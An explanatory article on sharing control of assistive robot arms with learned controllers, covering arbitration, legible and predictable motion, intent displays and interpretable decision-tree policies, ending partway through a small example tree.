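# Anticipating and overriding learned controllers when people and machines share control

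## What does it mean to share control with a learned controller?

In shared control, a person and a controller both determine the motion of one machine. The controller is a program that reads the machine's sensors and sets what its motors do next, many times a second. Engineers use shared control in surgical robots, cars, powered wheelchairs, prostheses and robotic arms, mostly where the machine is too hard for a person to operate alone and a program alone would fail too often. A controller is learned when a computer has fitted its rule for choosing actions to recorded examples or to the results of trial and error. Its makers can measure how often it succeeds, but they never wrote down what it should do in each case. The person sharing control therefore has to worry about whether they can tell what the program will do next and whether they can do anything about it.

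Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) complained in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* that researchers could not agree even on what counts as shared control. They defined it as a human and a robot "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle", a definition quoted in *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021). "Congruently" describes how sharing should go, but most problems start when the person and the program try to do different things.

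Shared autonomy is a narrower term than shared control, for cases in which the machine also infers the user's goal and acts towards it. Some writers use it more broadly, as in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), which includes a person and a robot who wrap gifts side by side without touching the same controls. The narrow sense is more useful for a person driving one machine, because a machine that infers a goal can fail in a new way, by moving flawlessly towards the wrong one.

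### A joystick, seven joints and two cups

A person sits in a powered wheelchair with a robotic arm mounted on its frame. Two cups stand on the table, 20 centimetres apart and about 60 centimetres from the robot's hand. The person wants the left one and has a joystick with two axes, forward-back and left-right. The arm has seven joints, which give it seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Six numbers specify the hand's position and orientation, so the arm has one extra degree of freedom, which lets it swing its elbow while keeping its hand still.

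Arms much like this are on the market. According to Disability Rights California's *How To Get Medi-Cal To Cover An Assistive Robotic Arm*, the Jaco arm is the only assistive robotic arm available in the United States that is registered with the Food and Drug Administration, and California's public health insurance added such arms to its equipment manual in 2024. Kinova's *Jaco Assistive robot user guide* describes four modes for driving the arm with a two-axis joystick: one moves the hand across the horizontal plane, another raises it and rolls the wrist, another tilts the wrist, and the last opens and closes the fingers. The user switches between them with a button. Even in manual driving, software works out the joint movements, but the user alone chooses where the hand goes.

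*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) reports that all this switching, which is needed because the interface has fewer axes than the robot, adds mental and physical effort and worsens performance. A better joystick often doesn't help, because many users can't operate more axes. In the home interviews and observations described in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), most participants could operate only one or two. They also distrusted fully autonomous robots and wanted to be in control at all times, which is a reason to share control with the robot instead of handing it over.

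Now add a learned controller and follow one turn of the control loop. Sensors report the angles of the joints, and a camera shows the table. The user pushes the stick to the left, which gives the machine two numbers. The controller then produces a command of its own from a rule that engineers call a policy. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it, in essence, as

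u = π(x, r)

where x is the current state (joint angles, the positions of the cups), r is a reference such as the target to reach, u is the command to the motors, and π is the policy that turns the one into the other. In a factory an engineer supplies r. On the wheelchair nobody types it in, because the choice of cup exists only in the user's head. Shared autonomy fills the gap with a guess. In the system that Javdani and colleagues built, a push to the left raises the computed probability that the user wants something on the left, and the assistance shifts that way.

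The machine then combines the two commands into one motion, using a rule called arbitration. Suppose the rule is to average them. The user commands 10 centimetres a second to the left, while the controller, aiming at the right-hand cup, commands 10 to the right and 10 forward. The sideways parts cancel, and the hand moves forward at 5 centimetres a second towards the gap between the cups. The user sees this and pushes again, and the loop repeats.

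Javdani and colleagues ran their control loop 50 times a second. At the Jaco's top speed of 20 centimetres a second, the hand moves 4 millimetres per cycle and reaches the cups in three seconds. If a user takes half a second to notice a mistake and push back, the loop has run 25 times and the hand has moved 10 centimetres.

When a person shares control with a learned controller, neither alone determines the resulting motion. According to *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), behaviour in the closed loop comes from the human command, the robot's assistance, the dynamics of the task and the information each side has. Even a user who knew exactly what the controller would do alone would still have to work out how it would respond to a push.

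### What learning changes

Javdani and colleagues wrote their controller by hand, which makes it a good foil. They had noticed that people move fast while the hand is far from an object and slow down to line it up. So they gave each possible grasp a cost that depends only on the distance d between the hand and that grasp:

C = c if d > δ, and C = c·d/δ if d ≤ δ

Here c is a constant and δ is the distance at which "near" begins. The controller chooses motion that keeps the expected total cost low across all the goals the user might have. When the arm is far away, it therefore makes progress towards every likely object at once. Close to a likely grasp, the cost falls, so the assistance weakens and the user finishes the grasp.

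Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) took the opposite approach in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*. They moved a robot arm by hand through tasks such as pouring, recorded each state of the arm with the motion that followed, and fitted a neural network to the pairs. The network takes the joystick's position and the arm's current state and returns motion for all the joints. Pushing the stick down should pour when the gripper holds a glass and do something else when the gripper is empty. The designers built the network to allow this dependence on the arm's state, but the network learned from the data, rather than from hand-written rules, when a push changes meaning and how far it tips the glass.

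One way to produce a policy is to copy demonstrations. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps those that earn a high score. Its most common form works without a model of the machine, and Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees for this form as "none intrinsic" in their overview of methods.

A learned controller may also change after delivery. Schoellig and colleagues separate offline learning, which ends before the machine is put to use, from online learning, which continues during use. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an assistive policy that its designers first trained on simulated movements and then refined through interactions with real users. Another system, SARI, learns from repeated interactions and hands control back when the user attempts an unfamiliar task, according to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based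 Shared Control* (2026). Such updates can improve the help, but they can also make the user's predictions wrong. Someone may have learned over a month that the arm always swings wide of the right-hand cup, and an overnight update can change that behavior without any visible sign.

Hand-written controllers can also surprise their users, although *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) credits methods without learning with predictable behaviour "in well-defined settings" and learned methods with adaptability. In its guide to the Jaco arm, Kinova warns that the arm will sometimes respond to a command differently from the description, because the software steers away from collisions and from postures in which the arm cannot move freely. The hand-written assistance of Javdani and colleagues drew the complaint that it "did things that I was not expecting", though its cost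 function fits on one line. Kinova can still explain the odd behaviour in a manual, whereas the maker of a fitted network can offer a success rate but not the reasons for what the network does.

### Anticipating, correcting and overriding

When people say that a user is "in control", they may mean that the user can anticipate, correct or override the machine. Anticipating means knowing what the machine will do before it does it. Correcting means changing the course of a motion while the controller keeps helping. For example, a user might nudge a robot arm towards the left cup while the controller still handles the approach and the grip. Overriding means replacing the controller's command at once, whatever the controller has inferred about the user's wishes. Real designs often provide only one of these powers.

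Javdani and colleagues list several systems that take over completely once their confidence in the predicted goal passes a threshold. If the wheelchair used such a system, and it ignored the stick until the reach was over, the user would know after a week that it picks whichever cup is nearer. They could then see a mistake coming but couldn't stop it.

The method of Javdani and colleagues lets users correct it easily, but they cannot switch it off. It adds its assistance to whatever the user commands, so a push on the joystick moves the robot hand directly and also redirects the assistance. In a grasping test, ten people finished faster and with less joystick movement than under an older method that held back until it was confident of the goal. They also felt significantly less in control, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". People who preferred the older method often pushed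 against the new one. They could change its motion but could not reliably predict it.

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a takeover mode that is nearly a pure override. It used a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot motion. Any push on the stick above a tiny threshold cuts the model's share of the hand's motion to zero, so the user does not need to know where the model was heading. But the user cannot adjust one part of the motion and leave the rest to the model, because a push to the left also cancels the model's forward reach and the turn of the wrist. When the stick returns to rest, the model has full control again. Letting go would stop a manually driven arm, but here the arm carries on, possibly towards the same wrong cup, since the override moved the hand without changing the model's instruction.

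Switching off the power is also an override, but a poor one for this kind of device. The Jaco falls when it loses power, and according to the guide, users should support its wrist first, which many of them cannot do.

A user who overrides the controller also takes back the job that was too hard. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, thirteen able-bodied people completed 34.5% of tasks on a real robot arm under manual control and 77.4% in takeover mode, while the model alone completed 8.3%. But in a separate case study, an experienced user with quadriplegia ranked manual control first, even though sharing control cut his task times on the real arm by 15.5% with no loss of success. He is only one person, but he is more like the user in the wheelchair than the thirteen able-bodied participants are.

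### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Engineers often propose "low-dimensional" control as the way to keep a machine manageable. The term means that a few numbers describe something, and whether this keeps the machine manageable depends on what those numbers describe.

The user's commands may be limited to two dimensions, as with a two-axis joystick. This limit reflects what the user's hands can do and doesn't indicate how complex the program is. Having few commands makes the device usable for someone with little movement, but it also leaves the user fewer ways to express a correction. A push to the left might mean "the other cup" or "same cup, but go round the sugar bowl".

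How well a user can anticipate a learned controller may depend on the controller's inputs. If it receives only the distances to two cups, a patient user could try it at a few dozen positions and map what it does. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, and no one can map the controller's response to all of them, so a user might not know whether a new tablecloth would change what it does.

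The learned part may instead be the controller's adjustable parameters, the numbers that a designer or a computer sets to shape the rule. The cost function above has two, c and δ. Schoellig and colleagues describe using Bayesian optimisation to tune a handful of such parameters in a few trials on the machine itself. The method uses the results so far to pick the next setting. The tuned controller keeps whatever properties its structure had before. This mainly helps the designer, and it helps the user only if they could already understand that structure.

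A learned controller can have few inputs or outputs but be very complex inside. The network of Losey and colleagues can run from two joystick axes and a short list of joint positions, but its parameters are neural network weights, which no user could read. The model in the study by Zhou and colleagues outputs only seven numbers per step, six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper. A user can easily replace these numbers with joystick input, but they are not easy to predict, because a very large network computes them from two camera views and a sentence of instruction.

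### The claim to test

Much of the case for simple, readable controllers depends on the claim that people can supervise what they can foresee. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) set out this claim in full in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. They want the human to lead the team by setting goals, watching the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong. They argue that the user therefore needs an accurate mental model of what the system can do, what it is doing, why, and what it will probably do next. Such a model lets the user supervise effectively and see when to intervene.

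This design principle from a review is plausible but needs evidence. It also needs a qualification, because the user whose arm ignores the stick can predict the arm perfectly but cannot supervise it. Foresight can help only when the user has a working correction or override and enough time to use it. When users have both, do those who can better predict the machine intervene at better moments?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested part of this. Sixty people each watched a seven-joint arm put 64 shapes into coloured holes, and pushed the arm by hand whenever they thought it was going wrong. The arm followed preset paths, though participants believed it was learning from them. For some participants it took the shortest route, for others it exaggerated its motion to reveal the target early, and for the rest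 it first moved towards the wrong targets. The style of motion made no significant difference to how accurately people judged when to step in, but the robot's success rate did. People let 11% of errors pass when the robot was heading for success in only a quarter of trials, and 3% when it was heading for success in three quarters. With ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of motion. But if supervision depends mainly on foresight, an arm that first moves towards the wrong hole should have misled more people than one that reveals its target early.

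## How can a user tell what the machine is about to do?

The people in Wang and colleagues' experiment had to work out from an arm's motion which hole it was heading for. In other cases, observers know where the arm is going and want to know how it will get there. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls motion legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal expects. Its experiments showed that the two properties can conflict.

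The user of a wheelchair-mounted arm needs its motion to be both legible and predictable. They know which cup they want but not which one the controller has picked, and legible motion reveals that choice. They then still have to tell a sensible detour from a fault, which is easier when the motion is predictable.

### From a path to a probability

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, built both measures on a cost C, a number for how wasteful a path looks to the observer. The simplest choice is the path's length. They assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient, so the predictability of a complete path falls as its cost rises:

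predictability = exp(−C)

Legibility depends on how likely each goal looks when the hand is only part of the way there. Let S be the starting point, Q the hand's present position, and V_G(Q) the cost of the best path from Q to a goal G. The observer's probability for G is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares reaching G by way of the path so far with going there directly. If the path so far is close to a direct route to G, G remains a good explanation of it.

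A legible path should push up the probability of the true goal G* early. The score is therefore an average over the whole motion, with more weight on the beginning:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

where T is the duration of the motion.

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), and two cups stand at (−3, 10) and (3, 10). The arm is going for the right-hand cup, cost is path length, and both cups seem equally likely at first. Each is √109 = 10.44 units from the start, so V_G(S) is the same for both, as is the length already travelled. These terms cancel, and only the remaining distances matter:

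P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_left − d_right)))

After 3 units on the straight line, the hand is at (0.86, 2.87). It is 7.44 units from the right-hand cup and 8.11 from the left-hand one. The difference is 0.67, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.66.

Suppose the hand first moves towards (2, 2.24), which is also 3 units from the start but well to the right. From there, the right-hand cup is 7.82 units away and the left-hand one 9.23. This difference of 1.41 gives a probability of 0.80 that the hand is heading for the right-hand cup. If it then goes straight to that cup, the total path is 10.83 units, about 4% longer than the direct one. At constant speed, the legibility score rises from 0.698 to 0.775.

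On the straight path, the observer reaches 0.80 confidence only after the hand has moved about 5 units. If a unit is 5 centimetres and the hand moves at the Jaco's top speed, the user reaches the same confidence half a second sooner with the bend, which may give them enough time to intervene.

The bent path is more legible but less predictable. Its predictability score is exp(−10.83), 68% of the straight path's exp(−10.44), because an observer who knows the goal expects the hand to go straight there. Bending the path further makes it even less predictable. Yet Dragan and Srinivasa showed that, with two goals and a standard smoothness penalty, a program can always raise the legibility score by pushing the path further sideways, however absurd the path becomes.

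The efficient path to a goal is both predictable and legible when no other goal could explain it. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a robot in a corridor, where the direct route to one end cannot also be the route to the other.

### What people expect of a robot arm

The formulas describe an imaginary observer, and real observers match them only loosely. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some viewers stopped the video once they thought they knew the target. They scored nothing if they were wrong, and if they were right, they scored more for answering earlier. These viewers averaged 6.75 on exaggerated paths and 5.73 on direct ones, a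 small but statistically significant difference. Random guessing would average 2.5.

Other viewers drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Direct paths matched better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. Five newcomers gave five different descriptions of how HERB would reach. One thought its big hand would have to come round the side to avoid knocking over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp from above. People share a lifetime of experience with human arms, but newcomers have little idea what is normal for a machine with seven joints. Any formula with a single cost function will therefore misjudge some users.

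In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose measuring people's expectations instead of assuming them, by collecting motions that people would choose or endorse for a given task and fitting a probability distribution to them. The more probable a robot's motion is under that distribution, the more predictable it is. Interventions would refine the estimate, since people probably did not expect a motion they often interrupt. The proposal's value will depend on how well a distribution fitted to some users and tasks carries over to others. Pagliarani and colleagues also warn against relying on averages, because one unexplained lunge can outweigh many ordinary reaches.

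Exaggerating a robot arm's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa capped the path's cost and raised the cap in steps, letting the path bend further each time. Among 297 viewers, legibility improved up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme version, with a cap of 320, were less confident of the goal than those who saw the version capped at 40, and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

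### Clutter, viewpoint and distraction

Adding a third cup at (9, 10), as far to the right of the target as the left-hand cup is to its left, makes the bent path less legible than the straight one. The new cup is further from the start, so the V_G(S) terms no longer cancel, but the method is the same. After 3 units on the straight path, the observer gives the target a probability of 0.45. After 3 units on the bent path, the observer gives the target only 0.37 and the new cup 0.54, because the bend away from the left-hand cup leads towards the new one. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to the middle one of several goals is the direct one.

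Real tables are often cluttered, which makes it harder to guess what a robot is reaching for. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people watch Baxter robots reach for objects and rank their guesses after each section of the motion. With 20 objects on the table, people's first guesses landed significantly further from the target than with five, whichever of two motion planners the robot used. The team had designed one planner to steer the hand away from every object except the target. It outperformed the older planner on the crowded table, but people still seemed unsure after the first section of the motion, when a warning would be most useful.

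The user's viewpoint also matters. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten legibility scores from earlier papers with the guesses of 640 people who watched parts of eight recorded reaches. The correlations were around 0.5, and some scores correlated in the wrong direction because they penalised long paths so heavily. In a second test, with 102 people, the same motion was easier or harder to read depending on the camera angle, which most of the scores ignore. Dragan's score wrongly rated the straight path as more legible. A wheelchair user sees a mounted arm from roughly the same position every day, so a designer could tailor the motion to that view. The user would easily see a sideways bend in the path but might hardly notice one directly away from them.

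Users also get distracted, which Goyal and colleagues model by dividing the cost by a number λ. A larger λ represents a more distracted observer, who draws weaker conclusions from the same motion. In the example with two cups, raising λ from 1 to 3 lowers the probability for the bent path from 0.80 to 0.62, and for the straight path from 0.66 to 0.56. In one of their studies, 45 people walked past a robot in a hallway. Legible motion helped them move smoothly even when they were distracted, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this benefit.

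In another study with 45 people, Goyal and colleagues asked which intention a robot should reveal. People walked more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination. The finding comes from hallways, but the question also applies to robot arms. A user who is sure that the arm is going for the right cup may still want to know which way it will go around the sugar bowl.

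### Legibility as a dial

Most work on legible motion concerns a robot with its own goal and a person who watches. In shared autonomy, the robot has only a guess about the user's goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that reveals this guess through its assistance. In one example, a user reaches for a tissue with a cup nearby. If the arm's guess is right but its motion is ambiguous, the user keeps steering unnecessarily. If the guess is wrong, the user finds out late and has more to undo.

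Planning a whole exaggerated path would be pointless here, because the user's next push would spoil it. The controller instead chooses one small action a at a time, from a cone of directions around the direct one, to maximise

λ·L(a) + Q(a)

Q(a) is higher the closer the action brings the hand to the guessed goal. L(a) is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, the probability that a user who wanted that goal would make the same move and the probability that a user who wanted the most easily confused alternative would. Here λ sets how much legibility counts and is separate from the λ for inattention. At zero the user gets ordinary assistance, and higher values produce more exaggeration.

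Twenty people tried the method in a two-dimensional simulation and fifteen with a six-jointed arm. Compared with ordinary assistance, the method significantly improved their understanding of the robot's guess and reduced their steering effort. Because these people were at the controls, the results are better evidence about shared control than results from people who watch videos.

With this design, the robot's intent is hard to read at the start of a reach. While the user is pushing the stick, the hand's motion combines both commands, so a lean to the right may come from the user. Liu and colleagues also give the robot more weight as the hand nears the goal, if the robot is confident, and leave the user's share at its baseline when the hand is far away. The robot's signal is therefore strongest late in the reach, whereas early clues count most in Dragan's score. Users can avoid this problem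 by letting go of the stick, which gives the robot full control, but then they have to trust it before they know its guess.

Legible motion towards the wrong goal also takes the hand further from the right one. Suppose the user in the two-cup example wants the left-hand cup, but the arm heads for the right-hand one and the user redirects it once they are 80% confident of its goal. If the hand began on the bent path, the user notices earlier, when the hand is further from the wrong cup, but the hand travels 12.2 units in all, compared with 11.8 if it began on the straight path.

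Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built the dial with diffusion models, neural networks that generate a motion by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, they generated many curved paths and scored each by how strongly its points favoured the true goal, with early points counting most. They ranked the paths from −1, the most ambiguous, to 1, the most legible, and trained a model to produce a path for any requested rank. A second model turns the path into robot actions. A setting of 0 gives a path from the middle of the ranking. They call this the most predictable setting, but it gives the direct path only if the curves bend about equally towards and away from the other goal.

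In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the robot's path changed smoothly as the legibility setting changed, and the robot always reached its target. At the top setting, the method matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier diffusion method designed only to maximize legibility.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses automatically between a legible path and an efficient one. It draws an ellipse between the hand and the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the program treats the scene as ambiguous and selects the legible path. Otherwise it selects the efficient one. The researchers left the original diffusion model unchanged and added small networks trained on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of 200 demonstrations. They tested the method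 on a block-reaching task, using a combined score for legibility and efficiency. In ambiguous scenes it scored 0.58, close to Legibility Diffuser's 0.61. In clear scenes it scored 0.74 against 0.43, because it did not exaggerate its movements unnecessarily.

Neither diffusion method has been tested with users. Both teams scored their paths with formulas, and Wallkotter and colleagues showed that such formulas only loosely match what people infer. The tests show that a designer can set the shape of a learned motion and still have it reach the target. We don't yet know whether people would understand the motion sooner, or whether they would find a changing style itself confusing. An arm that swings wide on a crowded table and goes straight on a clear one might seem inconsistent to someone who doesn't know the rule.

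Their slowness is another obstacle to using them in shared control. When Jacquet Crétides and colleagues ran their method on a real arm, it took about five seconds to compute a motion. The reach for the cups in the wheelchair example takes three seconds, and each push on the joystick could make the computed path obsolete.

### Showing the plan

A display avoids some of these problems because it can mark the guessed goal without bending the path. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, tested how much a display needs to show. Twenty-seven people used a game controller to make a Fetch robot grasp four objects on a table. All wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view. For nine people, the headset showed nothing about the assistance. Another nine saw a sphere around an object whenever the assistance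 system estimated a more than 50% chance that it was their goal. The last nine saw the sphere and also ghostly copies of the gripper at the points it would pass through next.

Each person first drove the robot alone and then with three levels of assistance, in random order. The robot's motion was a weighted average of the two commands, with the controller's weight at 25%, 50% or 99%. The stronger levels saved work: people needed 89 control actions per successful grasp when driving alone, 85 at the lowest level, 65 at the middle one and 44 at the highest. The display made a difference of its own, in how much of the motion people left to the controller:

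| Display | Share of the path with no user command | Predictability rating (1 to 5) | Usability score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.22 | 63 |
| Goal only | 39% | 2.26 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.15 | 77 |

People let go significantly more and rated the robot as significantly more predictable when the goal and path were displayed than when nothing was. The sphere alone made no significant difference to either measure. Usability scores also rose, but not significantly.

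Showing the goal alone did not help because the users already knew what they wanted. The sphere showed them only that the controller had guessed correctly, not why the arm moved as it did. Brooks and Szafir point out that an arm may have to move away from an object for a while to get around a joint limit. A user who sees the right object highlighted while the hand moves away from it has good reason to take over. The ghost grippers show that the detour is part of the plan.

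This explanation fits the ratings, but the experiment did not test it directly. Nobody saw the path without the sphere, and the ghost grippers reveal the goal anyway. With nine people per display, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the sphere.

People who let go of the controls more often are not necessarily better at intervening when the controller is wrong. Brooks and Szafir calculated the share of the path without user commands from successful grasps only, and they did not measure what people did when the controller chose the wrong object. A display that made users complacent would also have raised that share.

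Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*. They displayed the controller's probability for each object as a percentage. Twenty-five people online and ten with a real robot arm gave significantly less input when they could see the percentages. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people intervene more when the guess is wrong and let go when it is right. But their statistics cover total input without separating right guesses from wrong ones, so they support the claim about letting go better than the one about intervening.

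A display also changes what a push on the joystick means. Without a display, a user may keep pushing because they can't tell whether the robot has understood. A user who sees 90% beside the cup they want has little reason to push, so a continued push suggests that the guess is wrong. Hoegerman and colleagues built this into the controller's model of the user, which includes a penalty for the effort of each push. They multiplied that penalty by the probability on the screen, so the model treats pushing towards a goal the robot already favours as unlikely, and letting go as agreement. Twelve people needed fewer inputs in three kitchen tasks with this version than with the same display and an unmodified controller. The danger is that the controller will also infer agreement when a user lets go after looking away from the screen.

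Liu and colleagues object that displays need extra hardware and divide the user's attention between the arm and the feedback. A headset divides attention less because it places the images in the scene, but someone who eats with a robotic arm would have to wear it at every meal. Signals through touch leave the eyes free. Hoegerman and colleagues mention a wearable device that notifies the user by touch when the system is uncertain about their intent. Touch conveys a simple warning like this much better than a path through space, and some people with paralysis have little feeling where such a device would normally go. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that motion should show most of what the machine is about to do, with other signals to clear up what remains ambiguous, and that no signal should have to make up for motion that people can't follow.

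Displaying the path also requires the controller to have one planned. Brooks and Szafir's controller did, because it followed points recorded when an expert demonstrated each grasp in advance. A learned policy that computes one command at a time from the current state stores no planned path. To draw one, a designer has to run the policy forward in simulation and guess what the user will do in the meantime. If the guess is wrong, the displayed path will be wrong too.

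## Can a learned controller be written as a rule short enough to follow?

Motion and displays show what a controller has decided in the current situation. Someone who knew the controller's rule could also predict what it would do in new situations, if the rule were interpretable, meaning short enough for a person to work out its output by hand for a given input. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 88 works on readable policies. Decision trees are the most common form, and equations are the rarest.

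### What a person has to compute

A linear rule multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. From the car's position p and velocity v, the rule computes a score for each action:

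push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The controller chooses the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, with the car rolling right at v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the engine pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the engine pushes left. Each choice takes six multiplications. After a few tries, a person will notice that the engine mostly pushes the way the car is already rolling, which is much easier to remember than the weights.

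A person can follow a decision tree without doing arithmetic. The tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one input with a threshold, and every branch ends in a "leaf" that names an action. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees to networks that land a simulated spacecraft. In one of their examples, the craft's vertical velocity is −0.58 and its rate of rotation is −0.05. The vertical velocity is below −0.05, the rate of rotation is below 0.02, and the vertical velocity is also below −0.1, so the craft fires its main engine. These three comparisons show that the craft is braking because it is falling fast.

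A short program can mix conditions with arithmetic. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a learned program that picks a rule of thumb for ordering jobs in a factory. One of its lines is:

if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, then MWR

MWR gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. A person works out the weighted sum, checks whether it is positive and follows the branch. Even without the sum, a person can learn something from the signs of the weights. ST, which measures how much the operation times vary, has a large negative weight, so the program tends to avoid MWR when they vary a lot.

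Symbolic formulas can combine inputs in any way, including by division or powers. A made-up formula for the robot arm might set its speed, in centimetres a second, to 20·d/(d + 10), where d is the distance to the cup in centimetres. The arm would move at about 17 centimetres a second when it is 60 centimetres from the cup, and at 10 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres away. To predict the speed, a person has to substitute the distance and calculate. A tree with a fixed speed at each leaf would need many leaves to slow the arm down as smoothly.

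Kohler and colleagues distinguish between how hard it is to work out one action and how hard it is to read the whole rule. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves takes ten comparisons per action, but few people would read all of it. The user of a robot arm needs to know the whole rule, or at least the part that applies at the table, because nobody can trace a tree 50 times a second while the arm moves. Tracing a single decision is more useful afterwards, to find out why the arm went wrong.

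### Extracting a tree from a network

Neural networks are easier to train than trees, so many researchers train a network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely cited method called VIPER. It works as follows:

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning. Besides a choice of action, this provides Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s.
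2. Run the network, record the states it visits and its action in each, and fit a first tree to these pairs.
3. Let the tree drive. Record the states it visits, look up what the network would do in each, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a mistake there could cost.
5. Draw a new sample in which states appear in proportion to their weights, fit a new tree to it, and go back to step 3. After the last round, keep the tree that does best in tests.

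Letting the tree control the system matters because its mistakes lead to states the network never reaches, so a tree fitted only to the network's runs has no examples of how to recover. Kohler and colleagues found that copying only the network's runs worked worse on both simple control problems and simulated robots.

The weight in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected future reward if the network stays in control, and the minimum is over all possible actions. Suppose an arm can expect a reward of 10 for a reach. In open space, the worst move only wastes a little time and leaves 9.5, so the weight is 0.5. Beside a full cup, the worst move spills it and leaves nothing, so the weight is 10. The state beside the cup is then 20 times as likely to enter the sample, and the tree will devote more of its questions to getting it right. (The weights also apply to the first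 tree.)

On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes, counting both questions and leaves, that matched the network's perfect score. An older method that did not use the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For a simplified Pong, 31 nodes were enough, and a tree of three nodes, one question and two leaves, kept a pole upright on a moving cart. But Bastani and colleagues proved their performance guarantee for a related algorithm whose assumptions trees do not satisfy, so the evidence for the trees is their test scores. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

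Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that a computer could check them. They used a program to search for starting positions from which the simplified-Pong tree would lose. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss. The original network did not have this flaw. The team repaired the tree by adding one question at the top that leads to a safer action in that region, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. A neural network is much harder to repair this way, because each weight affects many decisions.

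*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that extraction fails when no reasonable tree comes close to the network. The alternative is to train a tree directly. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) does this for several control tasks and includes a demonstration with 14 physical robot cars. Networks are usually trained through many small adjustments, which is difficult with a tree because each of its questions has a yes-or-no answer. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore trains a soft tree, in which answers can lie between yes and no, and then converts it into an ordinary tree. The conversion barely changed the score on the cart and pole, from 500 to 499.5, but on a spacecraft-landing task the score fell from 97.9 to −88.

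### A tree for the two cups

A small tree for the wheelchair-mounted arm might look like this. The stick's sideways position runs from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right).

```
Is the stick below −0.2?
  yes: move towards the left cup
  no:  Is the stick above 0.2?
         yes: move towards the right cup
         no:  Is either cup within 8 cm of the hand?
                yes: stop
                no:  Is the left cup nearer than the right cup?
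                       yes: move towards the left cup
                       no:  move towards the right cup
```

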